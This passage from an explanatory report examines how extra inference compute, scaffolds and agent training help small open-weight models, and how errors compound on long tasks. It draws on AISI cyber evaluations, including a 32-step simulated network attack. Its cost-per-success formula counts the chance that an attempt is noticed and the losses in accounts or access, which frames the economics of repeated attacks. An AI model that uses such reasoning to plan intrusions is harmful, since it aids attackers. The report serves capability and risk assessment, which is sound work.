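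The compute-equivalent gain depends heavily on how much training compute helps on the benchmark. In one of their examples, 200 times more training compute raised a mathematics score by 20 points, and a better verifier raised it by 8. If the score rises evenly with the logarithm of training compute, those 8 points are worth a factor of 200^(8/20), or about 8. If the extra training had raised the score by only 10 points, the same 8 points would have been worth a factor of about 69. A high compute-equivalent gain can therefore mean that an enhancement is very good or that more training barely helps.

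Davidson and colleagues' 2023 estimates are now mainly of historical interest. Most of the techniques they reviewed improved performance as much as multiplying training compute by more than five would, and some as much as multiplying it by more than 20. For example, a closed GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters, plus a verifier choosing among 100 solutions, beat a 175-billion-parameter version on school mathematics, a gain equivalent to more than 26 times the training compute. A 300-million-parameter version of AlphaCode, a closed programming model, did better with a million samples than a 9-billion-parameter version did with a thousand, a gain of more than 100 times. One calculation for fine-tuning and voting on the MATH benchmark gave a gain of 1.2 million times, but Davidson and colleagues warned that such figures seemed implausible.

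They did no experiments of their own, and the researchers whose papers they drew on may have picked benchmarks that favored their own methods. They also gave no figure for many scaffolds, because a bare model cannot browse the web or run code no matter how long it is trained. This makes the measure least useful for some of the most important things users add. It works better for reasoning. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* puts the gain from early reasoning models at roughly 10 on math and science tests.

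The gain can also change with the size of the model, so a factor measured on one model may not hold for another a hundred times larger. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) therefore treats the gain as a function of training compute.

The value of extra inference compute is clearest when measured by the training compute it can replace. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) uses a simple model in which performance depends on training compute multiplied by inference compute, so a system trained with a tenth of the compute can perform as well if it uses ten times the inference compute. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson, who expected each technique to save about a factor of ten in training compute in exchange for somewhat more than ten times the inference compute. Their estimate does not imply that a thousand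 times the inference compute would replace a thousand times the training compute.

### Scores at budgets of millions of tokens

An inference-scaling curve shows how a score changes as the token budget grows. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute measured such curves in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They used seven benchmarks and up to 12 models from Anthropic and OpenAI, all closed and of undisclosed size. They ran six of the models on the five main benchmarks and an overlapping set on the two cybersecurity benchmarks.

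The researchers used a plain ReAct loop and allowed 5 million to 30 million tokens per run on the main benchmarks. When a model's working text passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the earlier part with the model's summary of it. The model could submit up to 999 answers per run, unless it kept repeating the same one. In half of the runs, it received the score for each answer.

| Benchmark | Content | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
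|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software repair | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench Hard | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

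The last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets. By this measure, extra compute helps more on Terminal-Bench than the small total gain suggests. That gain was small because the usual budget was already close to the test's token limit, and all six models were still improving when they reached it. On HealthBench, by contrast, more than 600 times the tokens made almost no difference. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain because the researchers had only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

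These scores are a form of coverage, because they count a task as solved if any submission was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the model learned whether each answer was right, and 8.3 points when it did not. Counting only the first or last submission lowered most scores, especially on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse.

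Extra attempts did help on HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, despite the near-zero gains there. Success rose by about 14 points on both between the first submission and the best one. Most of that improvement came within three or four submissions. After that, models tended to repeat themselves, so a larger budget added little.

### Success and the logarithm of tokens

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes earlier tests with the security company Irregular. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns of the scaffold's loop. The newer models, from November 2025, benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators usually allow. Older models improved less. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

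In AISI's tests, the success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens used, so each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points. If a tenfold increase adds 10 points, going from 40% to 60% takes 100 times as many tokens.

Repeated attempts offer a possible explanation. With k attempts, a model mostly solves the tasks it has more than a 1/k chance of solving on each attempt. Doubling k adds the tasks with a chance between 1/(2k) and 1/k. If a benchmark has about as many tasks in each such range, every doubling adds about the same number of points. This is only a rough analogy for a long run, where later steps build on earlier ones.

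The research organization METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) reports sharply diminishing returns to inference compute on this measure too. Because time horizons have no upper limit, the flattening is not simply a result of scores stopping at 100%.

### Which models gain most

Mathematics studies tend to find the largest gains in the weakest models. In Liu and colleagues' tests on MATH-500, a verifier raised the score of an open-weight model with 1 billion parameters by 40 points, and that of one with 72 billion by only 8. The AISI studies found nearly the reverse on FrontierMath, Terminal-Bench and a set of 71 cybersecurity exercises, where newer and stronger models usually gained more points from each tenfold increase in tokens. They found almost no such trend on Humanity's Last Exam or HealthBench.

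Part of the conflict comes from measuring gains in percentage points. The 72-billion-parameter model already scored 83.8%, so it could gain at most 16.2 points. The two gains are similar when measured by the share of errors removed, which was 54% for the small model and 49% for the large one.

The formula for independent attempts accounts for more of it. If something can recognize a correct attempt, ten attempts help as follows:

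| Chance of success in one attempt | Chance in ten attempts | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.9 |
| 1% | 9.6% | 8.6 |
| 23% | 92.7% | 69.7 |
| 90% | Almost 100% | 10.0 |
| 99% | Almost 100% | 1.0 |

The gain is greatest when the model solves a task about 23% of the time. A stronger model has little room to improve, and a much weaker one succeeds too rarely for extra attempts to help much. On school or competition mathematics, a small model may be near the middle of this table and a large one near the bottom, but on a hard cybersecurity task, the large model may be in the middle and the small one at the top. With 100 attempts, the gain peaks at a success rate of about 5%, so larger budgets favor weaker models, up to a point.

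*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the same pattern and warns against using a single rate of return for all tasks. Results sorted by difficulty mostly fit this pattern. In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026), extra compute added 8.5 points on medium tasks, where accuracy started at 53.0%, and little on easy ones. It added 9.0 points on hard tasks, where accuracy started at 8.4%, so extra compute can help even when the starting success rate is below 10%.

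Extra compute can also fail to help when a model solves none of the tasks to begin with. Yang and colleagues gave 30 command-line tasks to two open-weight models, Qwen3-Next with 80 billion parameters and GLM-5 with 744 billion. Neither model solved any of them, either in an ordinary run or when it first drafted several plans and chose the best. The test was limited because the models carried out only one plan each time. *Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) offers a theoretical reason to expect such failures. In its simplified model of learning, extra reasoning can increase errors when the training data contained too little of the skills that a task requires.

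In one AISI benchmark, a simulated attack on a company network, the oldest of the five models stopped improving early, apparently because it lacked the ability to go further. The newest also leveled off, but only after completing most of the steps.

A model's room to improve and existing ability do not fully explain how much it gains from extra compute. In *There Is No Free Loop*, Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) trained open-weight Qwen3.5 models with and without a loop that runs each token through some of the model's layers twice, which raises inference compute by about a quarter. On two mathematics tests, the loop raised the 0.8-billion-parameter model's average score from 44.2% to 48.3%, but the 4-billion and 9-billion-parameter models did not gain significantly. The larger models had plenty of room to improve. On a set of harder problems, the 4-billion-parameter model solved fewer than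 half and the 9-billion-parameter model scored 6 to 13 points higher, but the loop changed the 4-billion-parameter model's score by less than a point.

The value of extra compute also depends on whether it is spent on one long run or several short ones. When McFadyen and colleagues split the same total budget into ten separate runs, newer models benefited less than older ones on all five main benchmarks. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models solved fewer problems with ten short runs than with one long run. AISI notes that many earlier models struggled to keep track of their progress and recover from mistakes, so longer runs mostly wasted tokens.

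Much of the difference in gains from repeated attempts therefore comes from how much room a model has to improve and whether it has some chance of success on each attempt. To benefit from a long run, a model must also be able to use its earlier work, and stronger models have generally been better at this.

### Applying frontier results to small models

The two AISI studies do not show how many points a small model would gain from the same budgets. McFadyen and colleagues tested only closed flagship models and their close relatives. The newer models may have differed from the older ones in size, training data and practice on long tasks. Outsiders cannot separate these effects, so they cannot treat the trend across these models as a trend across sizes.

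Epoch AI found that models for home graphics cards trailed the best models by 6 to 12 months on benchmark scores. Two models with the same score at a small compute budget may improve by very different amounts as the budget grows, so a small model can't be assumed to match last year's frontier model at larger budgets. Developers may have trained the small model narrowly on contest problems, as with VibeThinker-3B, which would leave it poorly prepared for a run of several million tokens.

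The test setup also may not carry over to small models. A working text of 130,000 tokens can need more memory than a home graphics card has left after loading a small model, so the software would have to summarize more often and might lose details. A flat curve would also be hard to interpret, because a very small model might use up its whole budget repeating one failing command. McFadyen and colleagues' software stopped only repeated answers. The results of the 0.75-billion-parameter open-weight model that Wang and Huang tested depended heavily on a rule against repeating failed actions.

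A small model's score at one inference budget may likewise be far below what the model can reach. Estimating the gap requires curves of score against budget for small models themselves. AISI has separately tested open-weight models.

### Giving both models the same help

Comparisons are misleading when only one model gets a useful addition. Sukthanker and Cameron found that many of their smallest model's answers ran out of tokens before reaching a conclusion, so they added a rule that ends the reasoning shortly before the limit and makes the model answer. The rule raised the score of the model without the loop from 44% to 54%, above the 48% that the looped model scored without the rule. When both had the rule, the looped model scored 57.3%, compared with 54.8% for the best alternative use of the same compute. Giving the rule to only one of them would have made the loop look either useless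 or several times more helpful than it was.

Compute-equivalent gain has the same weakness, because it compares an enhanced model with larger models that lack the enhancement. Suppose an enhancement is worth ten times the training compute at every scale. A small model then performs like one trained with ten times the compute, but so does a large model, so the large model keeps its whole lead. The lead in training compute shrinks only if small models gain more, but Davidson and colleagues found that larger models often benefited more.

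Equal help can mean the same number of attempts or the same amount of compute, which usually gives the smaller model more attempts. Comparing models at equal attempts measures how they respond to a method, while comparing them at equal compute measures which one makes better use of fixed hardware. A comparison that gives extra help only to the small model can show, for instance, whether a home user can now match what a large model did in one attempt last year, but not that the small model has caught up with the large one.

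Yang and colleagues' comparison favored the cheaper models, which got extra compute while Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model of undisclosed size, answered once. Opus still led in three of four areas. It solved 57 of 60 mathematics problems, 148 of 160 tasks in simulated apps and 13 of 30 command-line tasks. The open-weight models' best results were 52, 82 and 3, all from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which has 748 billion parameters. In programming, gpt-oss-120b with two attempts beat Opus 97 to 93 out of 100. However, the machine that ran Opus's programs lacked a common software library, and the same programs scored 99 once the researchers supplied it. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also scored 99, with a single attempt.

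## Whether the gains reach long tasks

Most of the gains described so far are on short problems, such as contest questions or small programs. Much valuable work, and much harmful work, consists of long-horizon tasks, which take many steps that depend on earlier ones, so an early error affects everything after it. A small model that usually gets a single step right may still rarely finish such a task.

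### How errors compound

Suppose a task has 100 steps and one wrong step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish the task about 0.6% of the time (0.95^100 ≈ 0.006). At 99% per step, it finishes 37% of the time. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same relationship to calculate how long a task a model can complete with probability s. The answer is ln(s) / ln(p) steps, where p is the model's accuracy on one step. For a 50% chance of success, a model with 95% accuracy can manage about 14 steps, one with 99% about 69, and one with 99.9% about 693. A test of single steps would barely distinguish the last two models, although one can handle tasks ten times as long.

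A user can spend extra compute on the whole task or on each step. If a model with 95% accuracy per step repeats the whole 100-step task, it needs about 111 attempts for a 48% chance that at least one is correct, and the user still needs a way to identify that attempt. The model can instead answer each step three times and keep the majority answer, which is correct with probability p^3 + 3p^2(1 − p), or 99.3% when p is 0.95. It then completes all 100 steps 48% of the time, for three times the compute of a single attempt. With five answers per step, it completes them 89% of the time.

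Voting on each step works only if errors on a step are independent. If the model makes the same mistake every time it tries a step, that mistake will win the vote. The model must also be able to redo each step from the same starting point. That is easy when a step is a calculation, but harder when the model has to act and see what happens.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case for voting at each step. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models that attempted the whole puzzle in one go usually failed beyond five or six disks, which take 31 and 63 moves.

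Meyerson and colleagues' system, MAKER, handles each move separately. Each run of the model receives a general strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move, and returns the next move and the new position. For each move, the software keeps sampling answers until one is k votes ahead of every other. Let p be the probability that a single answer is right. In the worst case, all the wrong answers are identical, and the right answer wins the vote with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). If p is 0.99, a lead of three votes then gives a 34% chance of completing all the moves without an error, and a lead of four gives 99%. The lead required grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so the total number of runs grows only slightly faster than the length of the task.

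Splitting the task so finely is essential to this result. If each run made 1,000 moves, two runs would rarely produce the same correct sequence, and by Meyerson and colleagues' formula the cost at p = 0.99 would be more than 10,000 times higher.

The software also discards answers that are badly formatted or too long, because these often come from runs in which the model's reasoning has gone wrong. About 10% of answers longer than roughly 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 0.1% of shorter ones. With this filter and a lead of three votes, gpt-4.1-mini, a cheap closed OpenAI model of undisclosed size, made every move correctly.

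Meyerson and colleagues also tested other models on samples of single moves. They estimated that the open-weight gpt-oss-20b, which fits on a home graphics card, would have been the cheapest. They did not use it for the full run because the online service hosting it was less reliable, so the result for a small open-weight model is a projection.

The puzzle suited the method unusually well. The prompt supplied a strategy that works for any even number of disks, so the model never had to plan. A short description of the position contained everything a run needed. Each step had one correct answer, so software could compare the votes by exact match, and nothing irreversible happened before the vote ended. A few lines of ordinary code can also solve the puzzle, but Meyerson and colleagues were interested in the models' reliability rather than the solution.

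Errors were also rare and mostly unrelated. When gpt-4.1-mini answered the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves twice, it got no move wrong both times. But a few moves were much harder than the rest for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of sampling. On a less uniform task, a single step like that could make the vote fail. Meyerson and colleagues also tested a version in which the models divide up the task themselves. They report promising early results on multiplying large numbers, but leave open how many important problems can be divided this way.

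### Why models falter in long execution

The formula for compounding errors assumes that accuracy is the same at every step. Sinha and colleagues tested this assumption with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list that paired common words with numbers. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The models were open-weight Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, all small enough for a home graphics card when compressed. They had to answer without written reasoning.

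All but the two smallest models almost always got the first turn right, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time. A constant accuracy of about 95% per turn would produce the same result. Larger models completed more turns before making a mistake, even though the smaller ones had all the knowledge the task required.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns that the model reads before each answer. When they made every earlier answer correct, accuracy on turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so the length of the text itself lowers accuracy. This drop was smaller in larger models. When the researchers inserted wrong answers into the record, accuracy fell further, even in open-weight models with more than 200 billion parameters, because another error is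 a likely continuation of a text that contains a series of errors. They call this effect self-conditioning.

Written reasoning removed the effect in Qwen3 models, which were just as accurate on turn 100 when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Showing a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model only the most recent turns also helped it stay accurate for longer, but this is safe only when the model doesn't need the earlier ones. Asking models to recheck their totals worked less well. It helped the Gemma models at first, but the extra text soon filled their context windows, and the Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

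Voting on each turn barely helped the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, even with as many tokens as written reasoning would have used. This was probably because all the votes on a turn came from runs that had read the same flawed record, so their errors were related. Voting did help in MAKER's million-step result, where each run saw only the current position, which earlier votes had already checked. The benefit of step-level voting therefore depends on a scaffold that gives the model a clean and correct starting point each time.

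Similar failures occur in real work, which is far more complex than adding up numbers. Sinha and colleagues read another team's notes on failed runs from three agent benchmarks and looked for cases in which a model's earlier mistakes led it to repeat them. They found this pattern in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop (a simulated online store) and 48% on ALFWorld (a simulated household). These figures are rough because deciding which step of a run was wrong is often a matter of judgment.

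### Small models on longer tasks

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) measured how success changes with task length on more realistic work. They wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and sorted them by how long a person would need. Ten open-weight models attempted each task three times in a plain ReAct loop. For seven of the models, the table gives the share of attempts that fully succeeded.

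| Open-weight model | Parameters | Up to 5 minutes | 5–30 minutes | 30–120 minutes | Over 120 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 25.3% | 9.1% | 2.0% | 8.1% |
| Mistral Nemo | 12 billion | 53.5% | 12.1% | 12.1% | 8.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 24 billion | 73.7% | 52.5% | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Qwen3 30B | 30 billion | 75.8% | 47.5% | 22.2% | 34.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 32 billion | 80.8% | 59.6% | 44.4% | 51.5% |
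| MiniMax M2.5 | 229 billion | 93.9% | 93.9% | 81.8% | 82.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 671 billion | 92.9% | 92.9% | 84.8% | 79.8% |

The first five models fit on a home graphics card when compressed. For four of them, success rates fell far more on long tasks than they did for the two large models. The table also roughly indicates the small models' time horizons at 50% success. On these tasks, the 8-billion-parameter model's horizon was below five minutes, and the 12-billion-parameter model's was about five minutes. Qwen3 32B's success rate fell below 50% at a task length somewhere between half an hour and two hours, though it rose slightly on the longest tasks. Mistral Small's success rate stayed at or above 50% at every task length.

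These horizons depend heavily on the type of work. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight tool calls from a model, and the average score on document processing hardly fell as tasks got longer. Software engineering was much harder. On the two longest groups of software tasks, the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 succeeded in 82.3% of attempts, Mistral Small in 69.7%, Qwen3 32B in 21.2%, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, in 12.1%. Factors other than size clearly matter, and how a model was trained can matter more than its size.

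The test probably underestimates the Qwen3 models. Khanal and colleagues limited every model to 2,048 tokens of output per step and switched off the Qwen3 models' extended reasoning, which protected such models from the effects of their own earlier errors in Sinha and colleagues' experiment.

Khanal and colleagues argue that success falls faster as tasks get longer than compounding errors would predict. If a long task were equivalent to four short ones, Qwen3 30B would have completed 33% of tasks in the 30-to-120-minute group, but it completed only 22.2%. However, eight of the ten models did better on that group than the same calculation predicts, and Mistral Small did more than twice as well. The data therefore show that long tasks are harder for small models, but do not establish that errors generally compound faster than this calculation assumes.

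### Memory and restarts

Khanal and colleagues also gave each model a second scaffold with a simple memory. The model could save notes, and the software inserted all of them into the prompt on every later turn. On the two groups with the longest tasks, the memory did not raise the average partial-credit score of any of the ten models. The largest losses, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.14 for Kimi K2.5 and 0.13 for Mistral Small. Saving notes uses up steps, and the accumulating notes take up more of the context window.

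This is good evidence against one simple kind of memory. Sinha and colleagues' models also did better when they saw less of their own history. But other memory designs can help, as one did in Chen and colleagues' delivery test.

Breaking a long task into short ones and restarting the model for each helps when something can check each part and let the model try again. Khanal and colleagues estimate that restarting could raise Qwen3 30B's success on the longest tasks from 34.3% to 75.8%, its rate on short ones, but this overlooks the need to complete every part. If a task has four parts and the model completes each 75.8% of the time, it finishes all four only 33% of the time, which is no improvement. With a reliable check and one retry per part, it would finish all four 79% of the time.

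### Extra compute when actions can't be undone

Yang and colleagues found with their benchmark SELF-POT, published in October 2026, that the same methods can help on short problems and fail on long ones. They tested five low-cost open-weight models on 350 tasks in four areas, and fixed the task set before any test runs. Each model first made an ordinary attempt and then worked with up to two or four times the token budget. Every model call counted towards the budget and the cost, including calls to choose between answers or criticize them. For comparison, the closed model Claude Opus 5.5 made one ordinary attempt at each task.

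None of the five models is small. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with 748 billion parameters, had or tied for the best score on an ordinary attempt in every area.

| Area | Tasks | Flash, ordinary attempt | Flash, best with extra compute | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 60 | 76.7% | 86.7% | 95.0% |
| Contest programming | 100 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 93.0% |
| Work in simulated apps | 160 | 48.8% | 51.3% | 92.5% |
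| Command-line tasks | 30 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 43.3% |

In mathematics, making three attempts and choosing one raised the five models' scores by an average of 4.0 points. In programming, the software generated two programs and kept the one that passed more of the examples in the problem statement. This added an average of 6.2 points and never turned a success into a failure. Flash had no room to improve in programming, but GLM-5, which has 744 billion parameters, rose from 66% to 81%.

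On the two sets of agent tasks, no use of extra compute raised the average, and Opus had a large lead even without it. Flash matched or beat Opus on contest programming, where a missing software library lowered Opus's score by six points, but completed only about half as many app tasks as Opus. Flash therefore kept up with Opus on short programming problems but not on long tasks. The two kinds of task also differ in difficulty and in the feedback a model receives, so length alone may not explain the gap.

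The extra attempts on agent tasks were also limited to planning. Because actions in an app can change its state, Yang and colleagues had the model write two or four plans, choose one and carry out only that one. This restriction is realistic for tasks like sending a payment, but a programmer can often copy a project and let a model work on each copy separately. In Brown and colleagues' software-repair tests, where every attempt was a complete session, repeated attempts more than tripled coverage. Long tasks can therefore benefit from repeated attempts if the user can start again from the same state and test the result.

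Many failures on the app tasks happened before the model had done any work. With two plans to compare, 117 of gpt-oss-120b's 160 runs and 159 of MiniMax M2.5's failed this way, often because the model returned no plan or wrote a request to use a tool where the software expected a choice. Gpt-oss-120b completed 15 tasks in ordinary attempts and three with planning, and MiniMax fell from 19 to one. These results measure how well the models fit the software's format and are weak evidence about whether comparing plans is useful. Flash, which had fewer such problems, rose from 78 tasks to 82, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

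Regular self-review did more harm. When Flash reviewed its progress after every two turns, it completed 55 app tasks, down from 78, and no command-line tasks, down from three. Asking models to recheck their work also helped little in Sinha and colleagues' tests. Ordinary attempts avoid the problems of the planning stages, so they give the cleanest comparison with Opus. Their results still depend on the budget, since 13 of Flash's 30 command-line runs and eight of Opus's ended at a token or call limit.

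### Large open models on a 32-step attack

In cybersecurity, too, open-weight models trailed closed ones by more on long tasks than on short ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers tests from around July 2026 of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, both far too large for a home graphics card. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks that test a narrow skill, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro about as well as one released five months before it.

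The long test was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers. It had 32 sequential steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months before it and was not among the strongest closed models for this kind of task.

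One explanation is that errors compound, so a small difference in accuracy on short tasks can become a large one on long tasks. Under the compounding formula, a model with 98% accuracy per step has even odds of completing 34 steps, while one with 99% has even odds of completing 69. But GLM-5.2 kept pace with the newer Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. A step that a model cannot do blocks all the later ones, even if the model is reliable elsewhere. AISI could not tell whether the models stalled because they lacked a particular skill or because they could not sustain a long plan.

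AISI treats the results on long tasks as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. The networks also lacked active defenders. However, AISI did not tune its setup to the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. The lag of four to seven months describes the best open-weight models of any size, so it can't be applied to small ones.

### Small models trained as agents

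The strongest counter-evidence comes from small models trained to work inside a scaffold. In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B, the same open-weight model that lost track of a running total within 15 turns. They used 100,000 examples, each pairing a task with a step-by-step record of another model working on it. The resulting model, OpenThinkerAgent-32B, is also open-weight.

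| Benchmark | Qwen3-32B | OpenThinkerAgent-32B |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 29.1% | 54.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 7.5% | 26.2% |
| GAIA, 127 questions (general assistance) | 9.7% | 23.6% |
| FinanceAgent-Terminal (financial research) | 9.3% | 44.0% |
| Aider Polyglot (code editing) | 28.9% | 32.4% |
| Average of seven benchmarks | 22.8% | 44.8% |

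Raoof and colleagues did not use the last three benchmarks in the table while developing their training data, so the gains did not come only from preparing for particular tests. The gains were uneven, with only a small one on code editing. For each model, the researchers reported the better score from two scaffolds. A tester who tried only those two scaffolds on the original Qwen3-32B would have missed most of what the model could be trained to do.

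More than 100 smaller experiments, mostly on an 8-billion-parameter model, gave some idea of what made the training work. The choice of tasks made the biggest difference. On a 100-task version of SWE-Bench Verified, scores differed by about 30 points between the best and worst sources of tasks. Training also worked better when the researchers kept the records with more turns, which fits the idea that a model learns to sustain long work by seeing examples of it. The strongest available model was not always the best teacher. Raoof and colleagues have published the data and software, so others can repeat or improve the training.

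The AI developer Ornith (2026) reports much higher scores for its Ornith-1.5 models, released in August 2026. In training, the model proposes a task, writes a scaffold for it, and attempts the task several times inside that scaffold. A reward for success trains all three abilities. The training favors tasks that the model currently solves about 20% of the time, so the tasks get harder as the model improves.

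Two of these open-weight models are small. Ornith-1.5-9B, with 9 billion parameters, scored 47.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 70.6 on SWE-Bench Verified. Ornith-1.5-35B, which uses 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token, scored 68.5 and 79.0. Google's open-weight Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, scored 43.4 and 52.0 in the same comparison. Ornith-1.5-35B's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 was about four-fifths of the 85.0 scored by Claude Opus 4.8, a recent closed flagship. These are the developer's own figures, and a model trained on tasks and scaffolds like those in the benchmarks may do less well on unfamiliar work.

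In both projects, most of the gain came from training. The model learns in a scaffold, and a user still needs one to run the finished model, but a model without that training would not achieve the same result in the same scaffold. Raoof and colleagues' training still counts as post-release enhancement, as the training of s1 did.

These scores do not establish how well small models handle the hardest long tasks. An earlier DeepSeek Flash model scored 82.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in Ornith's comparison, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed only three of the 30 tasks that Yang and colleagues took from version 4.0. The tools and limits differed, but the newer version is almost certainly much harder, so a high score on the older one is a poor guide to performance on the newer one. Qwen4-35B-A3B scored 21.2 on version 4.1, according to Unsloth. That is nearly three times Qwen3-32B's score on the older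 and probably easier version 2.0, but the model still failed to complete almost four-fifths of the tasks.

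## What it costs to run a small model at scale

A model that completes a fifth of its tasks may still be worth running if attempts are cheap and software can identify the successes. The usual measure is cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. AISI credits the idea to Irregular, its partner in the cybersecurity tests.

### Choosing a budget per attempt

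Cost per success is high when the token budget is very small, because the model runs out of tokens before it can finish a task. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once most of the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular both found this pattern on difficult cybersecurity tasks.

In AISI's example, a model's success rate might rise from 5% with 2 million tokens to 30% with 50 million. If every attempt uses its full budget, each success takes an average of 40 million tokens at the smaller budget and 167 million at the larger one. If the same model succeeded only 0.5% of the time with 500,000 tokens, each success would take 100 million. The 2-million-token budget therefore uses the fewest tokens per success of the three, even though the model succeeds six times as often with 50 million.

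Cost per success is lowest if each attempt stops when another dollar spent on it becomes no more likely to bring a success than a dollar spent on a new attempt. Suppose the model starts to succeed at a budget of b₀, and its success rate then grows in proportion to ln(b/b₀), in line with the logarithmic rise in AISI's tests. If each attempt uses its full budget b, cost per success is proportional to b / ln(b/b₀). This is lowest at b = e × b₀, or about 2.7 times the budget at which the model first succeeds.

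The right budget therefore depends on what the user wants. Someone who only needs to solve any one of a thousand tasks can stop each attempt early and move on. If a particular task has to be done, the user may have to pay for a long run, because restarting doesn't help when the task can't be finished within the smaller budget. Long runs of closed frontier models were still fairly cheap in these tests. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular's ranged from under $1 on easy tasks to nearly $100 on a few hard ones.

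### Costs other than computing

Computing is only part of the cost. A fuller formula is

cost per success = (r + v + d × L) / p + S / n

Here r is the computing cost of one attempt, v is the cost of checking it, and p is the chance that it succeeds. If somebody notices the attempt and reacts, which happens with probability d, the user loses L. S is the one-off setup cost, mostly skilled labor, which the user spreads over n successes.

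Suppose an attempt costs one cent to run and succeeds 10% of the time. Computing costs 10 cents per success. If a person paid $30 an hour takes two minutes to check each attempt, checking adds $10 per success. If one attempt in 100 is noticed and costs the user $1,000 in lost accounts or access, that adds $100 per success. Halving the price of computing would save five cents of the roughly $110 total per success.

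Checking a small model's work can be expensive even when another model does it. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Jain, 2026) compared the closed model Claude Opus 5.5 writing code itself with Opus delegating the work to a local open-weight Qwen3-Coder model (30 billion parameters, 3 billion active). Opus alone passed the hidden tests in 15 of 15 trials, and the two delegation setups passed in 12 and 14. Opus cost less per success when it did the work itself, even though Jain counted the local model as free. Opus presumably spent more tokens on giving instructions and inspecting the results than it saved by delegating.

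Running a small model at scale also takes skilled time. Jain worked from July to October 2026 to make open-weight models usable in coding tools, and found that a configuration that worked for one model could not safely be copied to another. Once somebody publishes a working scaffold and instructions, everyone else needs much less skilled time.

### A home computer's token budget

At 50 tokens a second, a home computer takes 5.6 hours to write a million tokens and 23 days to write 100 million. This speed is realistic for one of the larger models that fit on a home graphics card. In *Qwen3.6-27B speed analysis*, Hessling measured an average of 52 tokens a second for an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters on an RTX 5090. Speeds ranged from 45 to 59 tokens a second and were lowest on long texts.

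Knoop and Holtmann (2026), in *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*, measured a power draw of roughly 350 watts for this card. At their US electricity price of 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about 4.2 cents an hour. Spreading the price of a $2,500 card over two years of constant use adds 14.3 cents, for a total of about 18.5 cents an hour. At that rate, generating a million tokens costs about $1, and 100 million about $100, not counting the rest of the computer. If the card runs only an hour a day over those two years, the hardware cost rises to $3.42 per hour of use. Someone who already owns the card for gaming pays only for the electricity.

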